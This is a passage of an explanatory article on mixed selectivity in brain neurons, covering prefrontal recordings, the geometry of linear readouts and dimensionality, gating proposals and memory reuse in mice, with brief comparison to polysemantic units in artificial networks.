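# Mixed selectivity: why single neurons in the brain respond to several things, and how they compare with polysemantic neurons in artificial networks

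## What it means for a neuron to respond to several things

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity changes with two or more unrelated things, such as what an animal sees and which rule it is following. Neuroscientists have found such neurons across much of the brain, especially in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, which supports planning and flexible behaviour. They disagree about why the mixing exists and how extensive it is. Artificial neural networks contain similar units, which researchers call polysemantic.

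A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which an experimenter can record with a fine electrode next to the cell. If the rate changes reliably when something in the experiment changes, the neuron is tuned to that thing, and a plot of the firing rate against it is called a tuning curve. A task variable is anything that varies in an experiment and that a neuron may respond to, such as the stimulus, the rule, the animal's choice or the reward. A condition is one combination of values of these variables, such as picture A under rule 2.

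### One feature per neuron, and the trouble with it

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set the pattern for decades of this work. In 1958 they had spent several hours on one cell in a cat's visual cortex when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument. In Hubel's words, quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint moving line that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

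In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cells from forty anaesthetised cats. For each cell they looked for the receptive field, the region of the retina where light can influence the cell's firing. They classed 233 of the fields as "simple", meaning that strips where light excites the cell lie alongside strips where light inhibits it. Among stationary stimuli, many of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light at one angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

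Results like this encouraged a general view of cortex, described in *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind* (Miller and Fusi, 2013), that a neuron might take part in many behaviours but its activity always "means" one thing, such as leftward motion. William Newsome, a neuroscientist at Stanford, was blunter in the Simons Foundation's *Neural Coding* (2020): "We had been stuck with simple stories for 50 years."

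Findings in the prefrontal cortex were hard to reconcile with this view. Freedman and colleagues (2001), in *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex*, trained monkeys to sort computer-generated images into cats and dogs. They made the images by blending prototypes, which let them set an exact category boundary. Two pictures that looked nearly alike could therefore belong to different categories. Prefrontal activity reflected an image's category, even after the experimenters retrained a monkey to sort the same images into new categories. About a third of the neurons they sampled showed this category-related activity.

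In 2000, Earl Miller and John Duncan defended the finding that about 30 percent of prefrontal neurons seemed to take part in a single categorisation task, according to *Brain Flexibility*, an MIT press release reprinted by Neuroscience News. The release does not name the experiment, but the cat-and-dog study from Miller's laboratory fits the description. Sceptics objected that the brain would never give so many cells to one task. Miller and Duncan answered that a cell that works on one task can also work on others. Later papers give similar figures for prefrontal cortex more generally. *Dynamic Coding for Flexible Cognitive Control* (Stokes, 2017) gives about 30 percent as typical for any task variable, and *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) puts the share that a demanding task engages at about 40 percent. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti point out that if each of those neurons had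 only one job, a monkey could learn only two or three tasks before its prefrontal cortex was full.

*Cognitive focus through adaptive neural coding in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Duncan and Miller, 2002) introduced the adaptive coding model. In this model, some frontal neurons have no fixed speciality and adjust their tuning to whatever matters for current behaviour. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that someone at a major meeting accused one of the theory's proponents of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

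In *Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2010), Cromer, Roy and Miller tested whether the same neurons respond to two unrelated categorisations. The same monkeys learned to distinguish cats from dogs and sports cars from sedans. Of 455 neurons, 167 distinguished the animals and 173 distinguished the cars. If these abilities were distributed independently, about 64 neurons would have had both. Instead, 104 did, and those neurons also showed the strongest category effects.

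This is good evidence against strict specialists, but more than half of the category-sensitive cells, 132 of 236, distinguished only one of the two sets. The same laboratory had just found separate representations when monkeys switched between two competing ways of sorting one set of images, and Cromer and colleagues suggest that the demands of the task determine which pattern appears. Each trial showed either animals or cars, never both, so the experiment could not test how a neuron combines two variables that are present together, which the later theory depends on.

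### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Take an experiment with two pictures and two rules. Let S stand for the stimulus, 0 for picture A and 1 for picture B, and let C stand for the context, 0 for rule 1 and 1 for rule 2. There are four conditions, and any four firing rates fit the formula

rate = baseline + a·S + b·C + g·S·C

Here a is the effect of switching the picture under rule 1, and b is the effect of switching the rule while picture A is showing. The product S·C is zero except when picture B appears under rule 2, so g is what that combination adds beyond the two separate effects.

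A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing depends on only one task variable, so either a or b is nonzero and the other coefficients, apart from the baseline, are zero. It has linear mixed selectivity if its firing is a sum of separate effects of two or more variables, so a and b are both nonzero and g is zero. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its firing depends on the combination of variables in a way that no sum of separate effects can reproduce, so g is nonzero. The table shows firing rates, in spikes per second, for an invented neuron of each kind with a baseline of 5.

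| Condition | S | C | Pure (a = 10) | Linear mixed (a = 10, b = 5) | Nonlinear mixed (a = 10, b = 5, g = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Picture B, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Picture A, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Picture B, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

The value of g is the effect of the picture under rule 2 minus its effect under rule 1. For the pure neuron this is (15 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 0. For the linear mixed neuron it is (20 − 10) − (15 − 5), which is also 0 because rule 2 adds 5 spikes whichever picture is showing. For the last neuron it is (30 − 10) − (15 − 5) = 10, because rule 2 doubles the response to either picture, adding 15 spikes for one and 5 for the other. Such multiplication is a common form of nonlinear mixing, and it was known long before the term existed. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights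 on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, point to the "gain fields" of parietal cortex, where eye position scales a neuron's response to a visual stimulus.

A neuron can respond to several things without any unusual cellular mechanism. Tye and colleagues describe a circuit in which one input neuron carries the cue, another carries the context, and both connect to a third. The third neuron fires only when its summed input passes a threshold. If either input alone falls short but the two together exceed the threshold, the neuron responds only to the combination. If the neuron instead operates in a range where its output rises in proportion to its input, the same wiring produces linear mixing.

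These labels depend on the experimenter's choice of variables. Tye and colleagues note that a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise is linear mixed if the two are separate variables, but pure if the variable is praise. Many of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, which are textbook specialists, needed a slit with the right angle in the right place, so they would count as nonlinear mixed if angle and position were the two variables. Researchers also classify some cells differently. Vaccari and colleagues offer the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a cell in the human brain that responded to pictures of that actress, as a rare case of high selectivity for one feature. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* lists it as a familiar case of nonlinear mixing, because the cell responds to a conjunction (female, actress, blonde) and to none of the parts.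 Both descriptions are defensible. Counts of pure neurons may also be too high, because a cell that looks pure in a simple task may not have been tested with enough variables.

### Activity space and the linear readout

The three kinds of selectivity matter because of what other neurons can do with the signals. To see this, draw a space with one axis per neuron. Each condition is then a point, placed by the firing rates it evokes. This is the activity space, and the number of independent directions needed to place all the points in it is the dimensionality of the activity. (The measure here is the plain geometric count of directions, with noise left out.)

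Suppose neuron 1 responds only to the picture, with 5 spikes per second for A and 15 for B, and neuron 2 responds only to the rule, with 5 for rule 1 and 15 for rule 2. If we plot their firing rates on two horizontal axes, the four conditions form a square. The firing rate of neuron 3 sets the height of each corner. If neuron 3 is the pure neuron from the table, the square tilts along one side. If it is the linear mixed neuron, the square tilts along both sides but stays flat, with a height of 20 at the corner for picture B under rule 2. The nonlinear neuron fires at 30 there, which puts that corner g = 10 units above the plane through the other three. The four points no longer lie in one plane but form a tetrahedron, so the dimensionality has risen from two to three.

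A downstream cell could take a weighted sum of the three firing rates and compare it with a threshold. This is a linear readout, a standard simplification of what one neuron can do with its inputs. The weights and threshold define a plane that divides the space in two, with the cell active on one side and silent on the other. If the task is to report picture B regardless of the rule, a threshold of 10 on neuron 1 is enough in all three arrangements.

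Pure and linear mixed neurons may not be enough when the correct response depends on the combination of picture and rule. Suppose the monkey must respond to picture A under rule 1 and to picture B under rule 2, and otherwise hold still, which computer scientists call the exclusive-or problem. If every neuron is pure or linear mixed, each firing rate is a sum of separate effects, so the readout's weighted sum must have the form k + m·S + n·C, where S is 0 for picture A and 1 for picture B, and C is 0 for rule 1 and 1 for rule 2. The values for the two conditions that call for a response add up to 2k + m + n, and so do the values for the other two. The first pair therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the second pair is below it, whatever the weights.

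With the nonlinear neuron in third place, the weights −3, −2 and 2 solve the problem. The weighted sums, in the order of the table, are −15, −25, −25 and −15, so a threshold of −20 separates the right pair from the wrong one. Tye and colleagues give a natural example of the problem, in which a mouse smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, later comes across both fruits, and should eat the one it smelled.

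With four conditions, this grouping and its mirror image are the only ones that a flat arrangement rules out. As the number of conditions grows, such groupings soon become the majority, and the argument that mixing provides flexibility starts from this fact. The same construction applies to artificial networks, with one axis for each unit. A polysemantic neuron is a unit in such a network that responds to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activity space.

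### Looking for mixing in real recordings

Researchers estimate the coefficients by regression. They first fit a neuron's firing rate with the separate variables, then add products of the variables and check whether the larger model predicts held-out data better. If it does, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The procedure is similar to an analysis of variance, where g would be the interaction term.

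The test is harder when animals move freely through a task, because the conditions can't be arranged in a neat grid. Yoo, Tu and Hayden (2021), in *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex during pursuit*, had two macaques play a video game. The monkey used a joystick to steer a circle around a screen and earned juice by catching a fleeing square. On a quarter of trials, it also had to dodge a triangular predator. The researchers recorded 167 neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of the frontal lobe with links to both navigation and movement areas. The firing of 151 of them depended on at least one of the variables tested. Roughly two thirds tracked the position of the monkey's own circle, and a similar share tracked the square's.

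These were largely the same cells. The better a neuron's firing tracked the monkey's own position, the better it tended to track the prey's (a correlation of 0.79 across neurons). But the prey tended to lower a cell's firing in the places where the monkey's circle raised it.

Tuning for several variables does not show how their effects combine, and the statistical model that Yoo and colleagues used to detect the tuning assumes that the effects multiply. They therefore tested this separately. For each neuron, they divided the screen into places where it fired a lot and places where it fired little, drew a tuning curve for direction of movement in each, and fitted a straight line relating one curve to the other. A slope other than 1 indicates multiplication, and an offset other than zero indicates addition. In the table, for example, the line relating the linear mixed neuron's rates under rule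 2 to its rates under rule 1 has a slope of 1 and an offset of 5, while the nonlinear neuron's line has a slope of 2 and an offset of zero.

The median slope was 0.85, significantly below 1, and for tuning to speed it was 0.77, though only just significant. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the neurons mix nonlinearly. They reserve the word "mixed" for this case and call additive neurons "multiplexed". They also write that there was little evidence of additive change, which is odd, since the median offset was 0.49 and clearly different from zero. The slope should also be interpreted cautiously, because noise in the curve on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line and raises its offset, so purely additive neurons could produce some of this pattern.

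In a second check, the gap between the top and bottom of a tuning curve grew with the average firing rate at each set of positions, with a median correlation of 0.23. If position merely added spikes, the gap would stay the same wherever the animal was, so this result weakly supports multiplication. It is slightly at odds with the first result, though, because a slope below 1 would ordinarily mean flatter tuning where the cell fires more, assuming that the high-rate curve was on the vertical axis.

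## The view that mixing lets one population serve many tasks

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and their colleagues argue that nonlinear mixing prepares a population of neurons for tasks the animal has not yet encountered. Fusi and colleagues explain that if the neurons mix variables in enough different ways, a simple linear readout can generate a huge number of different responses. The brain can then learn a new task by changing the readout's weights, without changing the population itself.

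### Counting what a readout can do

In the experiment with two pictures and two rules, any task that calls for one of two responses divides the four conditions into two groups. Each condition can go into either group, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible splits. When the conditions form the flat square, a linear readout can perform 14 of them. Two of these treat all four conditions alike, eight single out one condition, and four follow the picture or the rule alone. When the conditions form the tetrahedron, a linear readout can also perform the remaining two, exclusive-or and its complement.

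The gain here is only two splits, but it quickly becomes a larger share of all possible splits as an experimenter adds variables. The table gives the figures for variables with two values each, ignoring noise.

| Two-valued variables | Conditions | Possible splits | Splits a linear readout can perform if all neurons are pure or linear mixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
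| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |

Each new variable doubles the number of conditions, but pure and linear mixed neurons gain only one new direction from it. In general, c conditions allow 2^c splits. If the points for those conditions occupy D directions in activity space, and no accidental alignments get in the way, a linear readout can perform

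2 × [1 + (c − 1) + C(c − 1, 2) + … + C(c − 1, D)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the square, c is 4 and D is 2, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The tetrahedron has one more direction, so the sum gains a final 1 and the total rises to 16. (The corners of a cube do line up with one another, which is why the table has 104 for three variables and the formula would give 128.) Every further direction adds another term, until at D = c − 1 the total reaches 2^c and no split is out of reach.

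Nonlinear neurons supply the missing directions only if they differ from one another. Three two-valued variables produce eight conditions, which can occupy seven directions. Pure neurons provide three of these. Neurons sensitive to combinations of variables must provide the other four, one for each of the three pairs and one for all three variables together. A thousand neurons that all multiplied the same pair in the same way would add only one direction. This is why Tye and colleagues insist that responses be diverse as well as nonlinear.

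Experimenters can't see directions through the noise of real recordings very well, so Rigotti and colleagues reversed the reasoning. They estimated how many splits a linear readout could perform, called that number Nc, and took

d = log2(Nc)

as the dimensionality. If the readout can perform every split, Nc is 2^c and d equals c, the number of conditions. For the tetrahedron d is 4, one more than the three directions of the figure, because the readout's threshold gives it one more quantity to adjust. For the square d is log2(14), or about 3.8, so with only four conditions the measure barely distinguishes flat from full. Rigotti and colleagues state the relation for cases with a sufficiently large number of inputs.

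Shattering dimensionality is a related measure that gives partial credit. Researchers train a linear readout on each possible split, or on a sample of them, and average its accuracy on held-out trials. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the readout can perform every split. On the flat square, for instance, the best threshold for exclusive-or still gets three of the four conditions right. That partial success counts toward the average, whereas the split is just missing from Nc. Despite its name, shattering dimensionality is an accuracy and does not count directions.

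An animal may not need the full set of splits for any one task. According to Tye and colleagues, a network trained on a single hard task may need only a few nonlinear neurons of exactly the right kind, so its activity can remain fairly low-dimensional. High dimensionality is useful when no detailed information is available about which task the population will have to support, or when the animal must switch among many tasks. Learning can then happen at the readout alone, by a rule as simple as the perceptron's, which strengthens the active inputs when the readout should have fired but didn't, and weakens them when it fired but shouldn't have. Rigotti and colleagues tested this by training a simulated neuron on an invented task, using their recorded prefrontal activity as its input.

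### From Rosenblatt's middle layer to kernels

Tye and colleagues think that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, was probably the first to realise the importance of mixing. His original machine had a layer of units between the inputs and the output, with random connections to the inputs. Each unit therefore responded to an arbitrary combination of inputs, which let the machine solve problems that a linear readout of the raw inputs could not. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's famous book on perceptrons dealt with a different version.

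Later methods in machine learning perform the same expansion without building the middle layer. Take the picture S and the rule C as coordinates. Exclusive-or equals S + C − 2·S·C, so it is enough to add the product S·C as a third coordinate. With many variables the list of products becomes very long. A support vector machine, a type of classifier from the 1990s, avoids writing it out by using a kernel, a formula that compares two inputs as if someone had already expanded both. For the inputs (S, C) and (S′, C′), one common kernel is

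(1 + S·S′ + C·C′)² = 1 + 2SS′ + 2CC′ + S²S′² + C²C′² + 2(SC)(S′C′)

The last term compares the products, so a linear classifier using this kernel can solve exclusive-or without computing S·C as a separate quantity. Tye and colleagues describe such a classifier as equivalent to a simple network with a very large middle layer of nonlinear units.

*Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* explains that random networks with feedback, called "reservoirs", combine the current input with a state left by earlier inputs, so a unit's response can depend on both. An earlier reservoir model, trained on a movement-sequence task, developed units that mixed the location of a target with its place in the sequence, as neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex do.

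Rigotti and colleagues came to mixed selectivity through a similar problem in 2010. They were studying networks that hold a mental state, such as the current rule, as a stable pattern of activity and switch to another state in response to an event. Suppose such a network must keep its rule after a success and switch rules after an error. A neuron that is active only under rule 1 should be active at the next step if the rule was 1 and no error occurred, or if the rule was 2 and an error did. This is exclusive-or again, and the neuron is a readout of the network it belongs to. Tye and colleagues, who include Rigotti and Fusi, say they first clearly connected nonlinear mixed selectivity with the expansion of dimensionality in this work.

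It also suggests why the brain might need far more classifications than the animal's behaviour would indicate. In a network with feedback, every neuron has to produce the right output at every moment, given the activity of the others. Even a task with two possible responses may therefore require many different classifications before the animal responds.

### Four objects, two tests, 24 conditions

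Most of the later argument relies on an experiment that Rigotti, Fusi, Miller and colleagues published in 2013. Melissa Warden, then Miller's graduate student, had trained two monkeys to remember a pair of objects and the order in which they appeared. On each trial, a monkey gripped a bar and fixed its gaze, saw one of four objects, waited briefly, saw one of the other three, and waited again.

The monkey then took one of two memory tests, which alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition test, it watched a second sequence and let go of the bar if that sequence matched the first. In the recall test, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tests, the task had 24 conditions.

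The researchers analysed the activity of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the periods up to and including the second delay. Most of the neurons responded to at least one of the three variables in some period, and a large proportion mixed them nonlinearly. One neuron responded when object C came first, and more strongly during recognition blocks. No single variable explained the activity of another neuron, which preferred objects A and D in second place, but only in recall blocks and only if object C had come first.

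Rigotti and colleagues first asked whether the population carried information that a conventional analysis of single cells would miss. Experimenters usually call a neuron selective for the type of test if its average firing differs between recognition and recall. For each variable in turn, the team added noise to every neuron's responses so that its average firing was the same for each value of that variable, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They then tried to decode the variable from the whole population.

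Two hypothetical neurons show how this could work. The first fires at 15 spikes per second for picture A under rule 1 and for picture B under rule 2, and at 5 otherwise. The second fires at 15 for picture B and 5 for picture A under both rules. Averaged over the two pictures, each neuron fires at 10 spikes per second under either rule, so neither is selective for the rule in the conventional sense. But the two rates together identify the rule, because they differ under rule 1 and match under rule 2.

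Before the manipulation, decoding accuracy for all three variables peaked close to 100 percent. Afterwards, the team could still decode all three. Accuracy for the type of test began at chance and rose towards the level of the intact data as the trial went on and the monkey had more objects to remember. It was also higher with more neurons. Subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response, instead of adding noise, gave similar results.

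This part of the paper shows that the neurons carry information about the type of test, but not that a single downstream cell could use it. If every neuron has the same average rate in both tests, any weighted sum of their rates also has the same average in both, so no threshold on that sum can separate all the recognition conditions from all the recall conditions. A decoder would have to identify particular combinations before it could work out the type of test. The evidence that a linear readout can easily access information comes from the count of splits.

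### Sixteen million splits

The team made that count for two delay periods. The first has eight conditions, because the monkey has seen one of four objects in one of two tests. As they added neurons to the readout, the estimate rose and levelled off near the maximum of d = 8. In the second delay, which has 24 conditions, it levelled off near d = 24. With d = 24, a readout could perform 2^24 (about 16.8 million) splits, which covers every two-choice task possible on those conditions.

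For comparison, the researchers simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same level of noise, which gave fewer than 8 dimensions for the second delay. Adding more of these neurons would not help, because of the geometry of the task. There are four possible first objects, so a neuron's responses to them can be described by a baseline rate and three differences. The second object adds another three differences and the type of test adds one. The 24 points therefore lie within 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 directions, however many neurons there are. Linear mixed neurons are confined to the same seven directions, since their responses are sums of the same effects. Other directions require responses to particular combinations.

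Rigotti and colleagues found that neurons were typically active across many of the 24 conditions, and that the most selective cells contributed little to the population's high dimensionality. The high dimensionality therefore did not come from neurons that each respond to exactly one condition, like a "grandmother cell" that fires only for one's grandmother, although such neurons could also have produced it.

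In *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, MIT's news report on the paper, Trafton described the result in terms of how many tasks the model networks could learn. They could learn about 100 without mixed selectivity neurons and tens of millions with them. Miller said the capacity became "virtually unlimited" once these neurons made up about 30 percent of the network. These figures look like the counts of splits, since 100 is a little less than 2^7 and 2^24 is nearly 17 million. If so, a "task" here is one way of sorting the same 24 conditions into two groups. That is much less than the word usually means, and the count includes millions of arbitrary groupings that an animal would have no reason to learn.

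### When the monkeys made mistakes

If the monkeys depended on these extra dimensions, dimensionality should fall when they made errors. Only the recall test produced enough errors to check this, which left 12 conditions and 121 neurons. The estimated dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and dropped significantly on error trials.

The recordings show that the monkey had not forgotten the objects. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, and the researchers checked that this match was not due to the decoder reaching its maximum accuracy on both. They also ruled out differences in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons and in the proportion of neurons active. The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4 percent.

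They then split each neuron's response into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality was still higher on correct trials than on error trials when they removed the linear part, but the difference was negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. So the drop on error trials came from a weakening of the nonlinear part, which is the one that matters according to the theory.

This is the paper's best evidence that mixing is related to behaviour, though it remains a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could disturb the nonlinear responses and separately cause a wrong eye movement. On error trials, a linear readout could still recover everything the monkey had to remember. If the lost dimensions caused the mistakes, they must therefore have done so later, when the monkey had to combine its memory with the objects on the screen and make two eye movements in order. Rigotti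 and colleagues suggest that downstream cells failed to produce the response, but the recordings they analysed end before that step. Later experiments have looked at the link between dimensionality and performance in other tasks.

Their proposed cause is more speculative. Neurons mix task variables with other influences the experimenter doesn't control. When those influences vary a lot, the response to combinations changes from trial to trial and stops being useful. The team argues on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to this variation than purely selective ones, which would explain why simple information about the objects remained when information about the combinations did not.

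### What the maximum of 24 depends on

The second-delay estimate did not reach its maximum with the 237 recorded neurons alone, so the researchers created additional neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, a new neuron would respond to objects B, D, A and C as a recorded neuron had responded to A, B, C and D, respectively. Because four objects can be arranged in 24 orders, this method can produce a large artificial population with the same statistics as the real one.

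Relabelling a pure neuron always gives another pure neuron, so the procedure can't create mixed selectivity from pure neurons. But it can copy a nonlinear response to other combinations of objects. If one cell fires only for object C followed by object A in the recall test, relabelling produces a cell for each of the 12 ordered pairs in that test. The real prefrontal cortex might have many neurons for some pairs and none for others, and relabelling would hide this. Rigotti and colleagues report a check that relabelling adds no artificial dimensions, but the figure of 24 still describes a larger population that they expect to exist, on the assumption that the brain treats the four objects interchangeably.

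The neurons were also not all recorded in the same session. The researchers combined cells from different sessions as if they had been recorded at the same time, which discards any tendency of neighbouring cells to fluctuate together. They found that this made little difference to decoding accuracy. The effect is less certain for the larger artificial population, because nobody knows what its shared fluctuations would have been.

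Reaching the maximum is also a poor measure of how strongly the neurons mix. In the example with two pictures and two rules, raising one corner above the plane makes a tetrahedron whether it rises by 1 spike or 10. A small nonlinear effect is hard to detect in a few noisy neurons, but a readout with enough varied neurons can average out the noise and use it. Reaching the maximum therefore shows that the nonlinear part is present and varied enough, while the number of neurons needed to reach it is a better guide to how large the nonlinear part is.

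With 24 conditions the measure can't exceed 24, so a population capable of hundreds of dimensions would get the same score as one that could barely reach 24. Below that ceiling the formula is a rough guide. Without noise, a linear readout of the seven directions available to pure neurons could perform more than 2^8 splits of the 24 conditions, which would give a d above 8. The published value for simulated pure neurons is less than 8, so it must partly reflect noise or the way the team estimated the count. The contrast between the recorded and the simulated neurons is large enough to hold despite this imprecision, but "24 against 8" is not a ratio of measured directions.

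Another objection is that a downstream cell might compute combinations itself from a low-dimensional population, because real neurons can perform nonlinear operations in their dendrites, the branches that collect their inputs. Rigotti and colleagues accept that dendrites may matter, but they reply that if all the important mixing happened inside single cells, the firing rates would look low-dimensional, which they don't in these recordings.

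### Why the brain can't mix everything

The theory's more serious difficulty is that the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Laboratory tasks have few variables, sometimes only one or two, while everyday life has many. With V two-valued variables there are 2^V conditions, but the dimensionality of a population's activity can't exceed its number of neurons. Ten variables give 1,024 conditions, 20 give about a million, and 30 give more than a billion. A population that had to keep every combination separate would have too few neurons to cover an ordinary day. Separating every combination also makes it harder to apply what was learned in one situation to another.

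Tye and colleagues accept this arithmetic but argue that the brain rarely needs all the combinations at once. The variables that matter for finding food may overlap very little with those that matter for finding the way home. If 20 variables divide into two tasks with 10 each, covering every combination within each task takes 2^10 + 2^10 = 2,048 neurons, compared with 1,048,576 for mixing all 20. Four tasks of five variables each would take only 128.

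That saving comes from the way the world divides into tasks, and fixed wiring with a separate group of neurons for each task would also achieve it. Tye and colleagues also want the tasks to share neurons. In their example, four input neurons connect to a middle layer of three units, enough to mix two inputs completely. A context signal lets through one pair of inputs in the first context and the other pair in the second, so the same three units serve both. They call this gating and propose two ways the brain could do it quickly, without rewiring.

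The first is by oscillations, the rhythmic rise and fall in the excitability of large groups of neurons. If the cells for two features receive the same rhythm as a downstream neuron, they fire more easily when that neuron is also ready to fire, so their signals are more likely to combine. Cells outside the rhythm contribute less. Miller described a version of this to Trafton in 2013, saying that neurons might send different messages to different targets depending on which other cells they are synchronised with. Tye and colleagues also suggest that the electric fields around active neurons help to coordinate them, because a cell close to its firing threshold needs only a small push.

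Neuromodulators are the other candidate. These are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how readily neurons respond. Their effects begin within hundreds of milliseconds and sometimes last for hours. Because neurons carry different receptors for them, a chemical released over a wide area can still make some cells more active and others less active. Different branches of one neuron may also carry different receptors, which would let the chemical change which inputs affect the cell most. Tye and colleagues cite an experiment in the medial prefrontal cortex, where raising dopamine made signals about unpleasant stimuli stand out more clearly in neurons that project to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the brainstem. It did not do the same for signals about rewards, and prefrontal neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens became less active.

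This shows that a neuromodulator can favour one kind of information on one route out of the prefrontal cortex. The gating theory is more specific. It holds that a change in a rhythm or a chemical makes a population mix one set of variables in one context and another set in the next. For oscillations, Tye and colleagues mostly cite evidence that rhythms change with attention and brain state, which fits the theory but doesn't test whether those changes alter which variables the population mixes.

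Gating is also a form of nonlinear mixing. An experimenter would classify a neuron as nonlinear mixed if it responded to a feature in only one of two contexts. The proposal therefore only reduces the amount of mixing, by letting one variable, the context, control the others. The brain still has to work out which context the animal is in from the same large set of variables.

### Using the same memory twice

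Recent work on mice suggests that the brain could also use fewer neurons by having the same ones perform one operation, such as holding something in memory, on different kinds of content at different times. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, played mice two short tones, each either high or low, with a second of silence after each. The mouse then had to lick a spout if the tones matched and keep still if they didn't. This rule is the complement of exclusive-or, and the mice got it right 76 percent of the time.

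In the first silence, the mouse has to remember a tone. By the second, it has all the information it needs to decide, so it can forget the tones and remember whether to lick. The researchers recorded from 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex, an area further back that also takes part in such decisions. They trained a linear readout to tell from prefrontal activity in the first silence whether the tone had been high or low. With the same weights, the readout also predicted in the second silence whether the mouse was going to lick. A readout trained to predict licking from activity in the second silence could likewise identify the tone in the first.

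The researchers balanced the trials so that the first tone alone did not predict the correct response, which means the readout was not just reflecting a lingering memory of the tone. Low tones fell on the same side of the threshold as licking, and high tones on the same side as keeping still. Osako and colleagues suspect that this reflects the order of training, because the mice first learned with pairs that began with a low tone, in which a second low tone meant they should lick. The directions for the two memories were closer together in mice that performed better, but only in the prefrontal cortex. The shared memory direction did not appear when the mice only listened to the tones with the spout out of reach.

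The finding partly supports the theory of Rigotti, Fusi and Miller and partly conflicts with it. A prefrontal neuron that helps to store a tone and then a plan does two jobs, much as the theory predicts. But the population reuses one direction for both memories, whereas maximal dimensionality would give each its own. Reuse needs fewer neurons, and a readout that has learned to use one memory can use the other without further learning. The two memories would probably interfere if the animal ever had to hold both at once, which this task never requires. Osako and colleagues also found that the neurons fell into functional groups, with one prefrontal group contributing heavily to memory in both silences, which random mixing would not produce.

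The study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in August 2026, and Trafton (2026) described the result for MIT in *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*. That title overstates the result, because the memory direction was reused between two moments of a single task. According to the Picower Institute, where Osako and Mriganka Sur work, parietal neurons seemed to store only the tone. But the 2025 version of the paper reports that some parietal groups also distinguished licking from keeping still during the second silence, and that the shared memory direction was weaker in the parietal cortex than in the prefrontal cortex.

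*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026) reports that, in monkeys, different tasks drew on the same sets of directions for sensory information and for movement. During a task, the brain transformed activity in the relevant sensory directions into activity in the relevant movement directions. When the task changed, the monkey gradually updated its belief about which task it was doing and engaged the directions that the new one required. This resembles the selection that Tye and colleagues call for, at the level of whole populations, but it doesn't show whether rhythms or neuromodulators do the selecting. The prefrontal cortex also may not always share components across tasks. *Compositional architecture*, a study of prefrontal codes for task context and spatial memory, notes that earlier experiments had suggested that the components of working memory are specific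 to each task.

It is not yet known whether the mice need the shared memory group. Osako and colleagues used light to suppress activity in the whole prefrontal or parietal area. This impaired performance at almost every stage of the trial, so it could not separate one function from another. They silenced individual groups only in artificial networks trained to reproduce the mouse data. Removing the memory group impaired these networks late in each silent period but had little effect while the tones were playing. The Picower Institute says the team now plans to inhibit individual groups in mice at different points in the task.

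## The view that mixing protects a message from noise

Neurons respond unreliably to the same input. A cell may fire 12 spikes the first time an animal sees a picture and 17 the second, yet animals usually recognise what they see. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that nonlinear mixing partly explains why. Their argument does not assume a linear readout or an animal that switches between tasks, so if it is right, mixing should be useful even in parts of the brain that do one simple job.

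An older line of research, efficient coding, is about how neurons could remove redundancy from a signal so that each spike carries as much information as possible. But a message without redundancy is often easy for noise to corrupt, because a small change can turn it into another valid message. Engineers therefore put some redundancy back in a planned way. Johnston and colleagues propose that neurons do something similar by responding to combinations of variables.

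### Why the closest patterns matter most

Each condition has its own point in activity space, and noise pushes the activity away from that point. If the noise is the same in every direction, the best decoder picks the condition whose point is nearest to the observed activity. It makes a mistake when the noise carries the activity more than halfway towards another point. The smallest disturbance that can cause an error is therefore half the distance to the nearest neighbouring point, and small disturbances are much more common than large ones.

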